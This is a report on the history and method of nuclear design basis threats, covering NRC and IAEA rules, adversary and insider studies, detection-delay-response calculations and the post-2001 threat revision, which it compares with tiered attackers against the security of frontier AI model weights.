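# Design basis threats in nuclear security and attacker tiers for protecting AI model weights

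## What a design basis threat is and why model weights raise the same question

A design basis threat (DBT) is an official description of the attackers that a nuclear site must be able to defeat. It covers their number, weapons, tools and skills, whether an employee is helping them, and what they are trying to do. Engineers plan the site's fences, alarms and guard force against this description, and the regulator uses it to judge the result. Since 2023, a similar idea has guided plans to protect the weights of frontier AI models, the most capable models of their day. Weights are the learned numbers that hold a model's abilities. The attackers fall into five tiers, from amateurs to the top operations of the strongest states.

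The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the country's civilian reactors, defines a design basis threat (DBT) in its glossary entry *Design-basis threat (DBT)* as a description of the "type, composition, and capabilities of an adversary" against whom a security system must protect. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose guidance most of its member states have adopted, published a more explicit description in 2021. Its guide, *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements*, says that the adversary may come from inside or outside the site and that the DBT is used to test the protection as well as to design it.

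### The safety origin of "design basis"

The phrase "design basis" comes from reactor safety, where the hazard was an accident. Engineers in most industries learn from failures, but the people who built the first reactors had to anticipate them. In 1947 the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the NRC's predecessor, set up a Reactor Safeguard Committee to review the reactors that its laboratories and contractors proposed. "The trials had to be on paper because the actual errors could be catastrophic," its chairman, the physicist Edward Teller, recalled. The committee asked each designer to imagine the worst plausible accident and show that the reactor could prevent it or limit the damage.

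In the NRC's *Ensuring Safety in the First Temple of the Atom*, agency historian Thomas Wellock traces the term "maximum credible accident" to this exercise. His example is a small reactor on the North Carolina State campus, the world's first civilian reactor, which started up in September 1953. The committee was already worried about sabotage, along with fire and earthquakes, and the college's response included interlocks and extremely dense concrete shielding.

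Regulators soon put numbers on the imagined accident. In the NRC's *Severe Accident Regulatory Decisions* (2025), Hossein Nourbakhsh describes the assumptions behind the 1962 siting rule. The AEC's staff assumed that a core melts and immediately releases all of its noble gases, half of its iodine and 1 percent of its other solids into the containment building. From that release they could work out how much the building might leak, how well its sprays had to clean the air, and whether operators could stay in the control room. Nobody expected this exact accident, but it gave designers a definite case to build for.

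The NRC now classifies events at a plant largely by how likely they are. Some will probably happen at least once in a plant's life, and the plant must withstand them without fuel damage. A design-basis accident is not expected in that time, but the plant must still survive it with limited fuel damage and with offsite effects below a set limit. Severe accidents go beyond the design basis and, in the worst cases, melt the core and breach the containment. Engineers studied these too, but regulators wrote few direct requirements for them because they judged them so unlikely. The accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Fukushima in 2011 each led the NRC to reconsider where it had drawn the line between design-basis and severe accidents.

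### An adversary who chooses

Drawing such a line makes sense when the hazard is chance. Engineers can estimate how often a valve sticks if they have records from enough valves over enough years. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes how analysts adopted fault trees, which diagram how component failures combine, to calculate the odds of a whole system failing from such rates. Even for chance failures, estimates could vary widely. In a dispute that began in 1969, General Electric put the odds of one kind of failed emergency shutdown at less than one in 400 trillion, while a consultant to the AEC's safety committee thought the staff's figure of one in 1,000 for the unreliability of shutdown systems was entirely reasonable.

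Failure probabilities are a less reliable guide to attacks than to accidents. Dave Lochbaum of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, points out in *Nuclear Plant Security* (2016) that someone could deliberately set off the same string of malfunctions and errors that leads to an accident. Suppose a plant has two pumps, each of which fails once in a thousand demands. If the failures are independent, both fail together once in a million. A saboteur who knows the plant can disable both, so the one-in-a-million estimate doesn't apply to sabotage. Unlike an earthquake, an attacker can also study the building first, so a stronger front gate may only send him to the loading dock.

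There are also very few past incidents to count. In *Why a Design Basis Threat?* (1988), NRC official Robert Burnett explained that the Commission had concluded that certain facilities needed physical security but knew of no credible threat to design it against, so it used a hypothetical adversary. NRC staff studied the historical record, talked to experts on terrorism, crime and physical security, and picked characteristics that would produce the level of protection they wanted. The IAEA's first guide on the subject, *Development, Use and Maintenance of the Design Basis Threat* (2009), similarly states that a DBT draws on credible intelligence but is not meant to describe actual, prevailing threats.

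In nuclear security, an attacker beyond the design basis is one stronger than the facility's operator is required to defeat. The IAEA gives the state the main responsibility for such attackers because an operator may lack the means to stop them. The upper limit therefore depends on who can stop an attacker more than on how likely an attack is. Unlike an accident beyond the design basis in nuclear safety, which engineers judged too unlikely to design for fully, an attack beyond the design basis could be quite probable.

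### Threat, vulnerability, consequence and risk

In nuclear security, "threat" refers to the attacker rather than to anything that might go wrong. The IAEA breaks it into motivation (money, ideology, a grudge, coercion), intention (what the attacker means to do) and capability (numbers, skills, weapons, tools, access). A vulnerability is a weakness in the target, such as a rusted fence, and it exists whether or not anyone wants to exploit it. Consequence is the harm that a successful attack would cause. Risk combines threat, vulnerability and consequence, so it is very low if a weak fence protects only harmless gravel, even when the attackers are capable.

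Keeping threat and vulnerability separate takes some discipline. The IAEA warns officials not to drop an attacker from a DBT just because the site's current defences would stop that attacker. Otherwise, the operator could later remove those defences, because nothing in the DBT would require them.

Attackers can be outsiders, who must first gain access, or insiders, who have authorised access and commit or assist an attack, perhaps only by passing on a floor plan. Some insiders take the job to gain access, while others turn or give in to pressure years after they were hired. Insiders and outsiders can also work together. For example, a guard who switches off an alarm for an armed team can make much of a site's expensive security ineffective.

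Attackers also differ in what they want. A thief has to reach the material and leave with it, which gives the defenders a second chance to stop the theft at the exit. A saboteur only has to cause damage, and with a drone or a missile may never enter the site.

A regulator can turn a threat description into law in two ways. One is a performance-based rule, which specifies the attacker to be defeated and leaves the operator to design the protection. The NRC regulates American nuclear power plants this way, requiring their physical protection to defend against the DBT "with high assurance". Plants prove this partly through exercises. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities*, the law requires the NRC to hold exercises at each plant at least once every three years, in which a mock adversary force tries to break in and simulate damage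 to key safety equipment.

A prescriptive rule lists the protective measures an operator must install. The IAEA's example is the highest category of radioactive sources in use or storage. The regulator may base the list for these sources on a representative threat statement, which describes the attackers in less detail than a design basis threat and is not specific to any site. The operator follows the list and does not need to see the threat information behind it.

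Performance-based rules let operators fit protection to an unusual building, but the IAEA cautions that they require more money and skill from both regulator and operator. Under a prescriptive rule, an operator can meet every requirement and still fail to stop an attacker the regulator didn't anticipate. Many states combine the two and reserve performance-based rules for places where an attack would do the most harm.

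### Model weights, and why a stolen copy stays stolen

To train an AI model, a developer uses computers to process enormous amounts of data and adjust a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. The weights are the end product of the developer's spending on data, research and computing power. The research organisation RAND (2024) cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, two leading models of that time.

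Someone who copies the weights skips all of it. RAND lists only two other things a thief needs to use a stolen model. The first is computing power to run it, and RAND put the cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a fragment of a word). The second is knowledge of the model's architecture, the structure that the weights fit into. The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights, and a thief might work it out from the weights anyway.

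Ordinary customers never hold the weights. They send requests to the developer's servers, where the developer can refuse a request, record it or close the account. Someone who steals the weights can run the model on machines the developer doesn't control, which gives them what RAND calls a "nearly unrestrained ability to abuse" the model. One remaining restraint is that a very large model needs powerful hardware, but a thief can rent it.

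The IAEA's 2009 guide includes the recovery of stolen material among the things a state's security arrangements should provide for. Uranium is a physical object, so an inventory can reveal that some is missing, and recovering it takes it away from the thief. Copying model weights leaves the original file in place, so an inventory would not reveal the theft. If investigators seize a copy, they cannot know that it was the only one.

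Less dangerous models have already leaked. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. RAND adds that once a model is public, guarding particular copies of it has no value. A leaked model may matter less as newer ones overtake it, but nobody can recover every copy, so almost all of the protection has to work before the model leaks.

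A few features of model weights make them easier to defend. Frontier models take up terabytes, which makes a theft easier to notice or block than the theft of a short document, and most people who use the weights in their work don't need to read them in full. But customers expect the model to be online all day, so the developer cannot simply keep the weights offline. Weights can also be stolen entirely over a network, whereas the IAEA considers a cyber-attack alone very unlikely to be enough to remove nuclear material, because somebody still has to carry it out of the building.

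The comparison with nuclear sites has limits. RAND's analysis covers theft but not tampering with a model or knocking it offline, so it addresses only part of what a nuclear DBT normally covers. The potential harm from AI models is also less well understood. Physicists know roughly what a melted core releases, but RAND describes assessing whether a given AI model poses a large-scale danger to society as a nascent field.

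### Secure against whom?

A developer that updates its software promptly, insists on good passwords and keeps a guard at the door is probably secure against a lone hobbyist who tries some published flaws, finds them patched and gives up. RAND points out that a $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device, but the hobbyist would have to get it plugged in.

A criminal group with money can also bribe or threaten an engineer, or buy a software flaw that the manufacturer has not yet discovered. RAND uses $500,000 as an illustrative price for such a flaw in the Chrome browser. Whether the same company is secure against this group depends on how much the group expects to earn from the theft and how the company's employees respond to pressure.

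The company is very likely not secure against the intelligence service of a major state. The US Department of Defense alone set aside at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020. Such a service may already know of the flaw it needs from an earlier operation, so attacking one more target takes little extra effort. It can also get one of its own people hired at the company and wait. A year without a known attack doesn't show that the company is secure, because many of the national security experts whom RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

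The company is the same in all three cases. Whether it counts as secure depends on the attacker, which is why RAND sorted attackers into five tiers and proposed a level of security for each.

The rest of this report covers three questions that apply to both reactors and AI developers: how people describe the attacker and on what evidence, how they match each protective measure to that description, and who decides which attackers the operator has to stop. For nuclear sites, the state usually decides, though Jonathan Scott of Britain's National Nuclear Laboratory argued in *Design Basis Threat* (2018) that the method then depends on how well the state can predict and define threats, which is getting harder. AI developers have largely drawn up their own threat models. RAND accepts that they have good reasons to, since much of what they know cannot safely be shared, but it warns that one security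 team's idiosyncratic view could have effects far beyond the company.

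## The first American threat rules and how protection was sized to them, 1967 to 1994

The first American rule about attacks on reactors, issued by the AEC in 1967, exempted reactor owners from defending against enemies of the United States. The NRC, which took over reactor licensing in 1975, did not set out in a regulation which attackers owners had to stop until the late 1970s.

### The exemption for enemy attack

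Early in 1966 the utility Florida Power & Light applied to build two reactors at Turkey Point, about 25 miles south of Miami. Paul Siegel, who lived in Miami, asked to take part in the licensing hearing because he feared a bombing attack from Cuba. He was less worried about 1967 than about the years from 1970 to 2011, when the company expected to run the plant. The hearing board asked the AEC's commissioners whether it should consider enemy attack. The commissioners told it not to, because they were about to issue a regulation that formalized their established practice of not considering such attacks.

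That regulation, 10 CFR 50.13, took effect in October 1967. Its text in the Code of Federal Regulations, *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States* (1967), does not require licence applicants to provide design features or other measures against attacks, including sabotage, "by an enemy of the United States, whether a foreign government or other person".

Siegel challenged both the rule and the Turkey Point permits in court. According to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit's summary in *Siegel v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1968), the AEC believed that a civilian company could not accurately predict how an enemy would attack, or design a plant to withstand the attack. The country had always left such defence to the military, with all citizens sharing the burden. Much of the relevant information was classified, and the AEC did not want to air the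 rest in public hearings. It accepted that a reactor's containment building and rapid shutdown systems might help in an attack, but thought designing for the full range of modern weapons was impracticable.

The court sided with the AEC in August 1968. Judge McGowan wrote that Congress expected an applicant to prove his plant secure against "his own treachery, negligence, or incapacity", but not to show that it could survive whatever a foreign enemy might use against it in 1984. The court held only that the AEC had the power to leave enemy attack out of licensing, not that the law required it to.

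The AEC's reasons were mostly about what attackers could do, since a utility cannot shoot down missiles, but its wording depends on who the attacker is, exempting the owner from protecting against acts by "an enemy". These two criteria usually exempt the same attacks. But a foreign state could send three men with bolt cutters, and the wording would exempt the owner from stopping them even though an ordinary fence and a few guards might be enough. Reactor owners and the NRC argued over this gap in 1994.

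### Studying other crimes

The exemption did not specify which attackers a plant had to stop, and that question was becoming more pressing. Deinken's *Malevolent Acts and Nuclear Power* describes how three hijackers in November 1972 forced an airliner to circle the atomic facilities at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and threatened to crash it into the plant. The AEC maintained that a crash could not have caused an atomic explosion and might have released only a little radiation, but the plant still suspended operations.

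There were too few such incidents to show what a typical nuclear attacker looked like. In *The Potential for Nuclear Terrorism*, Jenkins (1977) found no evidence in the historical record that the groups he considered had tried to acquire nuclear material. He thought it was impossible to say whether any of them ever would.

Sandia Laboratories, a government contractor that developed physical protection for nuclear sites, therefore hired RAND to study crimes that an attack on such a site might resemble. *Attributes of Potential Adversaries to U.S. Nuclear Programs*, a Sandia paper by Fine, reports that RAND's analysts looked into several hundred incidents and picked nearly 200 for closer study. For each, they recorded features such as the number of attackers, their weapons, tools and transport, how well they had planned, how much danger they would accept, and whether an insider had helped.

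Of these cases, 46 were "task force" crimes, in which specialists came together for a single job against a target such as a bank vault or a museum. Almost all succeeded. Fine warns that failures were hard to find, because professional criminals tend to call off jobs that look too risky and failed jobs get less publicity. The sample therefore can't show how often good security works. Another 32 cases were terrorist assaults, mostly on poorly defended targets, and 23 of those arose from the conflict in the Middle East. The remaining 108 were bombings in the United States between 1965 and 1976, mostly of places with little or no security.

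Fine combined the typical values into one composite group of three to six people with handguns, shotguns and automatic weapons. They carried portable power tools and a limited amount of high explosive, and traveled in ordinary commercial vehicles. They had planned well, would risk capture or injury, and might have help from an insider.

Fine also built a "high-level" composite from the highest value of each attribute in the data. This group had 12 to 20 members, aircraft, and weapons that need a crew to operate. He considered it artificial because no single incident combined these features. The most dedicated attackers were terrorists, and the most technically skilled were burglars. He thought a group with the highest level of every attribute would be extremely rare outside a national military.

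Neither composite showed who might attack a reactor. Fine warned against reading the typical profile as "the threat to U.S. nuclear programs", and he saw nothing to stop a real group from exceeding it. His more useful conclusion was that anyone in the United States could get weapons, explosives and tools without much trouble, but that ingenuity, military or criminal skill, technical knowledge, dedication and a cooperative insider were harder to come by. He thought these scarcer attributes often decided whether an attack succeeded.

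RAND published its own account in DeLeon, Jenkins and colleagues (1978), *Attributes of Potential Criminal Adversaries of U.S. Nuclear Programs*. By then the analysts had added industrial sabotage and military commando raids. The raids involved trained soldiers, unlike the bank thefts and bombings. The analysts also examined how long each kind of action took, which a designer needs to know to decide how long a door has to hold.

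In June 1977 the NRC's commissioners asked for a similar study of the people who might attack a nuclear facility. The resulting *Generic Adversary Characteristics Summary Report* (Stewart, Davidson and colleagues, 1979) drew on interviews and more than 650 articles, books, memoranda and other documents. *Generic Adversary Characteristics and the Potential Threat to Licensed Nuclear Activities*, a talk by Mullen, one of the study's authors, lists the six groups the study profiled: terrorists, organised criminals, extremist protesters, disoriented people, disgruntled employees and miscellaneous criminals.

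An open armed assault was one of the least likely methods of attack. Even dedicated terrorists usually preferred to get inside before showing their weapons. Physical danger seemed to deter, to some extent, everyone except psychotic attackers, and professional criminals often recruited insiders. Mullen also questioned designing a defence around a fixed number of attackers, because motivation and dedication seemed to affect success at least as much as group size. Regulators would find that advice hard to follow, because engineers can't design a guard force for an unspecified level of dedication.

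### Thieves and saboteurs on the inside

The commissioners were struck by how often attackers relied on insiders, and they ordered a second study. For that study, *Potential Threat to Licensed Nuclear Activities from Insiders* by Mullen, Davidson and Jones, the staff started with over 200 insider crimes from banks, drug firms, the military and elsewhere. They dropped the cases in which the victim's security had little in common with a nuclear site's, which left 115, including seven from the nuclear industry. They rated the security as strong in 45 of these and weak in the other 70.

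Conspiracies were more common where security was strong. They accounted for 18 of the 45 cases there (40 percent), compared with 16 of the 70 under weak security (23 percent). One explanation is that a thief needs accomplices when an organisation splits up duties and checks its staff. Another is that the sample contains only crimes that came to light. It would miss a lone thief who beat a strong system undetected, while a conspiracy is more likely to be exposed because more people might talk.

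Thieves and saboteurs behaved differently. Mullen reported that 70 percent of the thefts involved a single insider and that about three-quarters of the identified motives were financial. The largest share of thefts, 38 percent, occurred six to ten years after the insider was hired. Saboteurs acted alone in 85 percent of cases, and about two-thirds of them struck within two years of being hired. Roughly a third of the sabotage was unplanned. The sabotage figures come from few cases, as Mullen stressed, so the contrast is more reliable than the percentages.

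Pre-employment screening had a limited effect on these patterns. Among thieves who had passed a full background investigation or its equivalent, about 60 percent acted alone, and less thorough screening made little difference to how often thieves conspired. A clearance could keep out people with false identities or a relevant criminal record, but not those who would fall into debt or develop a grievance five years later. The NRC's staff therefore paired clearances with supervisors trained to notice changes in behaviour.

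### The threat written into 10 CFR 73.1

The NRC set its first design basis threats in the late 1970s, in section 73.1 of the same volume of regulations. According to Mullen and her co-authors, the commissioners relied on earlier staff analysis, research by contractors and other agencies, and public comment. In *Protection Against Malevolent Use of Vehicles at Nuclear Power Plants* (1994), the NRC confirmed that it had worked from comparable events elsewhere.

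The design basis threat had two versions. One applied to radiological sabotage, a deliberate act that could endanger the public by exposing it to radiation. The other applied to theft of strategic special nuclear material (plutonium, uranium-233 or highly enriched uranium) in "formula quantities", which are amounts that matter for a weapon. The threshold is 5 kilograms of uranium-235, or 2 kilograms of plutonium or uranium-233, because the formula counts each gram of plutonium or uranium-233 as 2.5 grams.

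For sabotage, the outside attackers were "several persons" who might use violence, stealth or deception and could carry equipment and explosives by hand. A knowledgeable insider might help them by passing them information, letting them in, disabling alarms or joining the attack. A reactor also had to withstand one insider acting alone, who could be an employee in any position.

The theft version also included outsiders with inside help, but it further required a site holding weapons-usable material to protect against a conspiracy among insiders in any position, who might have tools, substitute material, false documents or detailed knowledge of the plant. The insider study came out after the NRC had set these threats. Its figures give some support for treating the two crimes differently, since most sabotage involved one person while nearly a third of thefts were conspiracies. But reactors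 are strongly protected, and the same study found more conspiracies at strongly protected sites.

The published text described the kinds of attacker a plant had to stop but never specified how many people "several" meant, so outsiders could not tell how strong the attackers were. The NRC gave licensees some of the details in guidance that it kept from the public as Safeguards Information, its category for sensitive but unclassified security details.

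The sabotage version did not include vehicles. In the mid-1970s the NRC had proposed barriers to keep ground vehicles away from a plant's vital areas, which hold the equipment needed to prevent a radioactive release, but then decided not to require them. When it reviewed the question again in 1986, the agency acknowledged that a chain-link fence would not stop a car, but said that guards with shoulder-fired weapons would respond quickly and limit what the intruders could do.

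The NRC considered truck bombs in the same decade, after attacks in the Middle East. In June 1988 it chose contingency plans over permanent protection, and in June 1991 it rejected a petition to add explosive-laden vehicles to the design basis threat. It based the rejection mostly on the record of past attacks. There had been only one truck bomb attack in the United States, in 1970, and none in the rest of the Western Hemisphere. There had been none anywhere outside areas of civil unrest, and none against a nuclear facility.

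### February 1993 and the vehicle rule

On 7 February 1993 a driver forced a vehicle into the protected area of Three Mile Island Unit 1 in Pennsylvania. Later that month a van bomb with the force of 500 to 1,500 pounds of TNT exploded at the World Trade Center in New York. On 29 June the NRC's commissioners ordered a change to the design basis threat for sabotage (Taylor, 1994, *Amendments to 10 CFR Part 73 to Protect Against Malevolent Use*). The final rule appeared on 1 August 1994.

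NRC staff concluded from the intrusion that a vehicle gave attackers advantages the staff had not considered in 1986. The bombing undid much of the 1991 reasoning. The NRC noted that the plotters had organised inside the United States and bought their materials on the open market, and concluded that someone could now build a vehicle bomb with less chance of advance warning.

The NRC still saw no sign of an actual vehicle threat to American reactors. It said it aimed to keep a "prudent margin" between the low threat it estimated and the higher one that plants had to be able to defeat. The industry's main trade body on the subject, the Nuclear Management and Resources Council, objected that this margin was undefined, and it had a point, since the NRC never specified the margin's size. But the 1991 decision had shown the risk of relying on precedent. A new tactic has no precedent until someone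 uses it, and someone used this one 20 months after the decision.

Utilities and the NRC's own Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards also complained that the agency had not quantified the risk. The NRC answered that any probability it assigned to a terrorist attack would be arbitrary, but its analysts did calculate what could happen if attackers placed the bomb at the worst spots inside one real plant's protected area. They found that the contribution to core damage could be high. The calculation covered only the effects of a bomb already in place, so the NRC still had to rely on judgement when it decided to assume one.

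The NRC based its description of the vehicle and its explosives on several hundred vehicle bombings around the world over roughly a decade. According to the companion regulatory guide of the same title (1994), plants had to protect against several persons using a four-wheel-drive vehicle to bring themselves and their hand-carried equipment close to vital areas, and against a four-wheel-drive vehicle bomb. After the industry complained that the draft seemed to combine the two, the NRC clarified that they were separate attacks. It also declined to assume that attackers would first blow a hole in the barrier, partly because they would then lose the surprise that made a vehicle useful.

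The exemption for enemy attack, 10 CFR 50.13, came up again when utilities argued that it relieved them of defending against truck bombs, which they said were the work of an enemy of the United States. The NRC replied that the 1967 rule grew out of a proposal to make a reactor withstand missiles from Cuba, and that a vehicle barrier was far more practical. The vehicle, explosives and know-how were all available domestically, so an attacker needed no foreign sponsor. In effect, the NRC read the exemption in light of the AEC's reasons for it and considered whether a plant could reasonably stop this kind of attack. Under that reading, an owner can't refuse to put up a barrier merely because a foreign government might send the truck.

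Cost shaped the final rule too. The NRC had decided that neither event required it to redefine "adequate protection", the legal minimum that owners must meet whatever the price, so it had to show that the rule would make plants substantially safer at a justified cost. Every plant had to install barriers against vehicle intrusion. If full protection against the bomb would cost more than the extra safety was worth, an owner could propose less protection, as long as it was still substantial.

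### Detection, delay and response

Engineers judge whether a site can stop the attackers in its threat statement by comparing the time the attackers still need to finish with the time the guards need to reach them.

Detection means that a sensor goes off or a guard notices something, and someone confirms that it is a real attack. Delay is the time that fences, doors, walls and distance add to the attack. It is useful only after detection, because undetected attackers can take as long as they need to get through a barrier. Response covers everything from the alarm until enough armed guards are in position to confront the attackers, including relaying the alarm and travelling.

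The critical detection point is the last place on the attackers' route where an alarm still leaves the guards enough time to stop the attack. Detection after that point is too late, however good the sensor. The probability of interruption is the chance that at least one alarm goes off at or before the critical detection point. If the alarms work independently, it equals one minus the product of the chances that each alarm up to that point fails.

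Reaching the attackers is only part of the job, as the guards also have to win. The probability of neutralisation is the chance that they do, given that they have arrived in time. Analysts estimate it from exercises, simulated fights or expert judgement. The whole system's effectiveness is then:

effectiveness = probability of interruption × probability of neutralisation

At a hypothetical site, attackers must cross a fence, break through a door and cut into a vault. Each sensor can detect them only once, when they reach its barrier and before they start working on it. The guards need 300 seconds to respond.

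| Barrier | Chance of detection | Delay | Time left after an alarm here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fence | 0.5 | 10 seconds | 340 seconds |
| Door | 0.8 | 90 seconds | 330 seconds |
| Vault | 0.9 | 240 seconds | 240 seconds |

Alarms at the fence and the door are timely because they leave more than 300 seconds, but an alarm at the vault leaves only 240. The door is therefore the critical detection point, and the vault's sensor does not raise the probability of interruption, even though it is the best on the site. The fence sensor misses the attackers 50 percent of the time and the door sensor misses them 20 percent of the time. The probability that both miss them is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, so the probability of interruption is 0.9. If the guards win 80 percent of the fights they reach in time, the system's effectiveness is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

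If the regulator then adds better cutting tools to the stated threat, and the vault holds for only 120 seconds, a fence alarm leaves the guards 220 seconds and a door alarm leaves them 210. They need 300, so the probability of interruption drops from 0.9 to zero. Nothing at the site has changed, but the system no longer stops the attack it is required to stop.

The probability of interruption drops in steps as the vault gets weaker. It stays at 0.9 until the delay at the vault falls below 210 seconds. The door alarm then comes too late, and the probability falls to 0.5, the chance of detection at the fence. Below 200 seconds, the fence alarm also comes too late. A site can therefore lose a lot of delay without changing the calculated probability, then fail after losing a few more seconds.

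The owner can restore the probability of interruption to 0.9 by stationing guards closer, so that they arrive in 200 seconds, or by adding 90 seconds of delay somewhere beyond the door sensor. Either change would make the fence and door alarms timely again. A perfect sensor on the vault wouldn't help, because its alarm would leave the guards only 120 seconds. Improving the fence sensor, the weakest at the site, wouldn't help either until the guards arrive sooner or the barriers last longer.

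### EASI and uncertain times

In practice, guards' response times and attackers' cutting speeds vary. In the 1970s Sandia developed a model called EASI (Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption) to account for this variation. The analyst enters the chance of detection at each barrier, the chance that the alarm message reaches the guards, and an average and standard deviation for each delay and for the response time. EASI assumes the times are normally distributed. For each barrier, it multiplies the chance that the first successful alarm happens there by the chance that the guards then arrive in time, and it adds up the results.

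This makes the invented site look worse. If every time has a standard deviation of 30 percent of its average and messages always get through, the probability of interruption is about 0.58. That is well short of 0.9, because a margin of 30 or 40 seconds is thin when the response time can easily vary by 90. Better cutting tools lower the probability to about 0.18, and faster guards then raise it to about 0.54. The probability now changes gradually rather than in steps, but the better tools still remove about two-thirds of the protection.

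EASI examines one route at a time, so an analyst has to repeat the exercise for every plausible way in. The site is only as well protected as its weakest route, since an attacker who has studied the site will probably choose that one. The result also depends on the accuracy of the inputs. The delay times come from tests with particular tools, so the result does not apply if the attackers bring a tool that nobody tested.

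### When one line decides the design

Several phrases in 10 CFR 73.1 can change the result as much as the cutting tools do. For example, the inside helper may disable alarms. On the original site, with simple fixed times, silencing the door sensor leaves only the fence to provide timely detection. The probability of interruption falls to 0.5 and the system's effectiveness to 0.4. The calculation relied on the alarms being independent, but an insider can break that assumption, just as a saboteur can disable both of a plant's supposedly independent pumps.

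The attackers' goal also matters. At the site with the weaker vault and the original guards, saboteurs finish once they get through the vault, so interruption is zero. Thieves also have to get out. If that takes them another 120 seconds, the fence and door alarms leave 340 and 330 seconds respectively, and interruption returns to 0.9. The same building and guards therefore pass the test for theft but fail the one for sabotage, which is a practical reason to keep separate threat statements for the two.

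The number of attackers mostly affects the second term in the formula, the guards' chance of winning. If the regulator doubles the assumed number of attackers and that chance falls from 0.8 to 0.4, effectiveness at the original site falls from 0.72 to 0.36. Better sensors could raise effectiveness to 0.4 at most. To raise it further, the owner would need more guards, better weapons or stronger defensive positions, and these cost money every year.

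The same is true of vehicles at real plants. A car can cross in seconds ground that takes a person on foot much longer, and a chain-link fence barely slows it. In 1986 the NRC relied on guards to make up for the lost time, and in 1994 it required barriers that restored the time they had to respond. A vehicle bomb was a different problem because guards cannot stop the attack once the bomb explodes. The NRC told owners to assume that it would go off where the vehicle hit the barrier. Owners could still change how far the barrier stood from the equipment that keeps the reactor safe, and whether backup equipment elsewhere in the plant would survive the blast.

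## How the threat was rewritten after September 2001, and who had a say

Nuclear power plants were among the targets that al-Qaeda first considered for the attacks of 11 September 2001. The hijackers meant to die, worked in four teams and used airliners, which no plant guard could stop. The NRC's published design basis threat at the time was "several persons" with hand-carried weapons, a four-wheel-drive vehicle and perhaps a helper inside the plant. The agency replaced it in 2003 through orders whose details it kept secret, and in 2007 through a regulation that the public could read and comment on.

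### The orders of April 2003

On 29 April 2003 the NRC ordered US nuclear power plants to defend against a stronger attacker. The details are protected as Safeguards Information, but *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), an audit by Congress's investigative agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), explains how the NRC arrived at them. According to the audit, plants had to prepare for more attackers, a wider range of weapons and a larger vehicle bomb. Owners had a year to submit new security plans and another six months to carry them out. The industry's trade body, the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), put the cost of security improvements since September 2001 at over $1.2 billion across all 65 sites.

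NRC staff had started developing a screening process in 1999 to decide which capabilities to recommend for the DBT. They first dropped anything already in the DBT and anything a foreign military was more likely than a terrorist group to use. For the rest, they considered who had used the capability, how often, against what kind of target, and whether it was for sale on the open or black market. They gave less weight to attacks in countries with an insurgency or civil war, because they thought terrorists would find it harder to organise in the United States. The NRC had reasoned about truck bombs in much the same way in 1991.

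The staff set the number of attackers within the size range of most known terrorist cells. They rejected a larger number because a bigger group would be easier to detect before it struck, and they thought several cells would not necessarily converge on one plant. Critics later asked why plants didn't have to stop at least 19 people, the number of hijackers in 2001. The NRC responded in its final rule, *Design Basis Threat* (2007), and its response shows how much the number depends on what counts as one attack. The government's official terrorism report for 2001 described four separate but coordinated hijackings, which would mean groups of four or five, while the FBI counted a single act by four teams, which would mean a group of 19. The NRC said it considered both in a statistical analysis of hundreds of attacks, including the rare large ones, but it did not publish the number it chose.

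Some choices depended more on the target than on the attacker. To set the size of a bomb carried by boat, the staff looked at past waterborne bombs and at what nearby boats could carry. They also reasoned that a bomb of the size they recommended could already do significant damage to a plant's water intake, so a larger one would add little. But a larger bomb could do the same damage from farther away, so the size chosen still affects where a barrier has to go.

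### What changed after the industry saw the draft

NRC analysts normally finished their assessment before anyone outside government commented on it. In January 2003, to save time, they sent a draft to the industry, other federal agencies and affected states while they were still analysing the intelligence. The NRC asked the industry what a private guard force could reasonably defend against, how much the defences would cost and how long they would take to install.

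NEI objected to three parts of the draft. The staff sent the commissioners a revised version in April, and the commissioners made further changes.

| Element | NEI's objection | Staff's April version | Commissioners' decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle bomb | Attackers were unlikely to use one so large, police would probably detect it, and some sites lacked the land to keep it at a safe distance | The smaller size that NEI had proposed | Accepted the smaller size |
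| Weapons | One would make the plants' bullet-resistant shielding obsolete; another would cost $1 million to $7 million per site, plus up to $2 million a year | A shorter list, without several weapons that NEI had opposed | Removed two more weapons |
| Violent insider | Defences would cost $2 million to $8 million per site for equipment, plus $5 million a year for staff | Kept | Kept, but allowed plants to reduce the likelihood through background checks, drug tests and psychological evaluations |

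The staff justified shrinking the vehicle bomb by saying that terrorists had rarely used one as large as the draft proposed and that including it would not be reasonable or practical. The second reason concerns what plants can manage rather than what attackers might do, so it was a policy question for the commissioners. One commissioner preferred the larger bomb and suggested exempting sites without enough land. The NRC would then have known which plants could not defend against the threat it considered plausible. The majority instead adopted the smaller bomb for every plant.

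The commissioners' decision on weapons is harder to explain from the intelligence. They removed two weapons, one of which the staff had kept over NEI's objection because terrorists had used it extensively since the 1970s. Staff had reported that one of the two weapons had been found in caches in the United States, and that the other appeared in captured terrorist training videos and was readily available. The memorandum recording the decision gave no reason for it.

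The commissioners disagreed in their individual votes about whether to include two weapons. One said the weapons were typical of an enemy of the United States, and 10 CFR 50.13 exempts owners from defending against attacks by such enemies. Another accepted that the weapons were becoming more likely but wanted staff to assess whether private guards could reasonably face them. A third wanted to include both and told GAO that the defence against one of them was affordable. The commissioners also reduced the weight each attacker could carry, partly because a heavy load might slow the attackers down.

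### GAO's audit and the NRC's reply

GAO compared successive drafts of the DBT with NEI's comments, read the commissioners' votes and interviewed three of the four commissioners who had taken part. It found the process generally logical and well defined, and most of the final DBT matched the staff's original recommendations. But it also found that staff had made changes the industry wanted "even though the intelligence information had not changed". GAO concluded that this made it look as if the NRC had based the threat partly on what the industry considered feasible.

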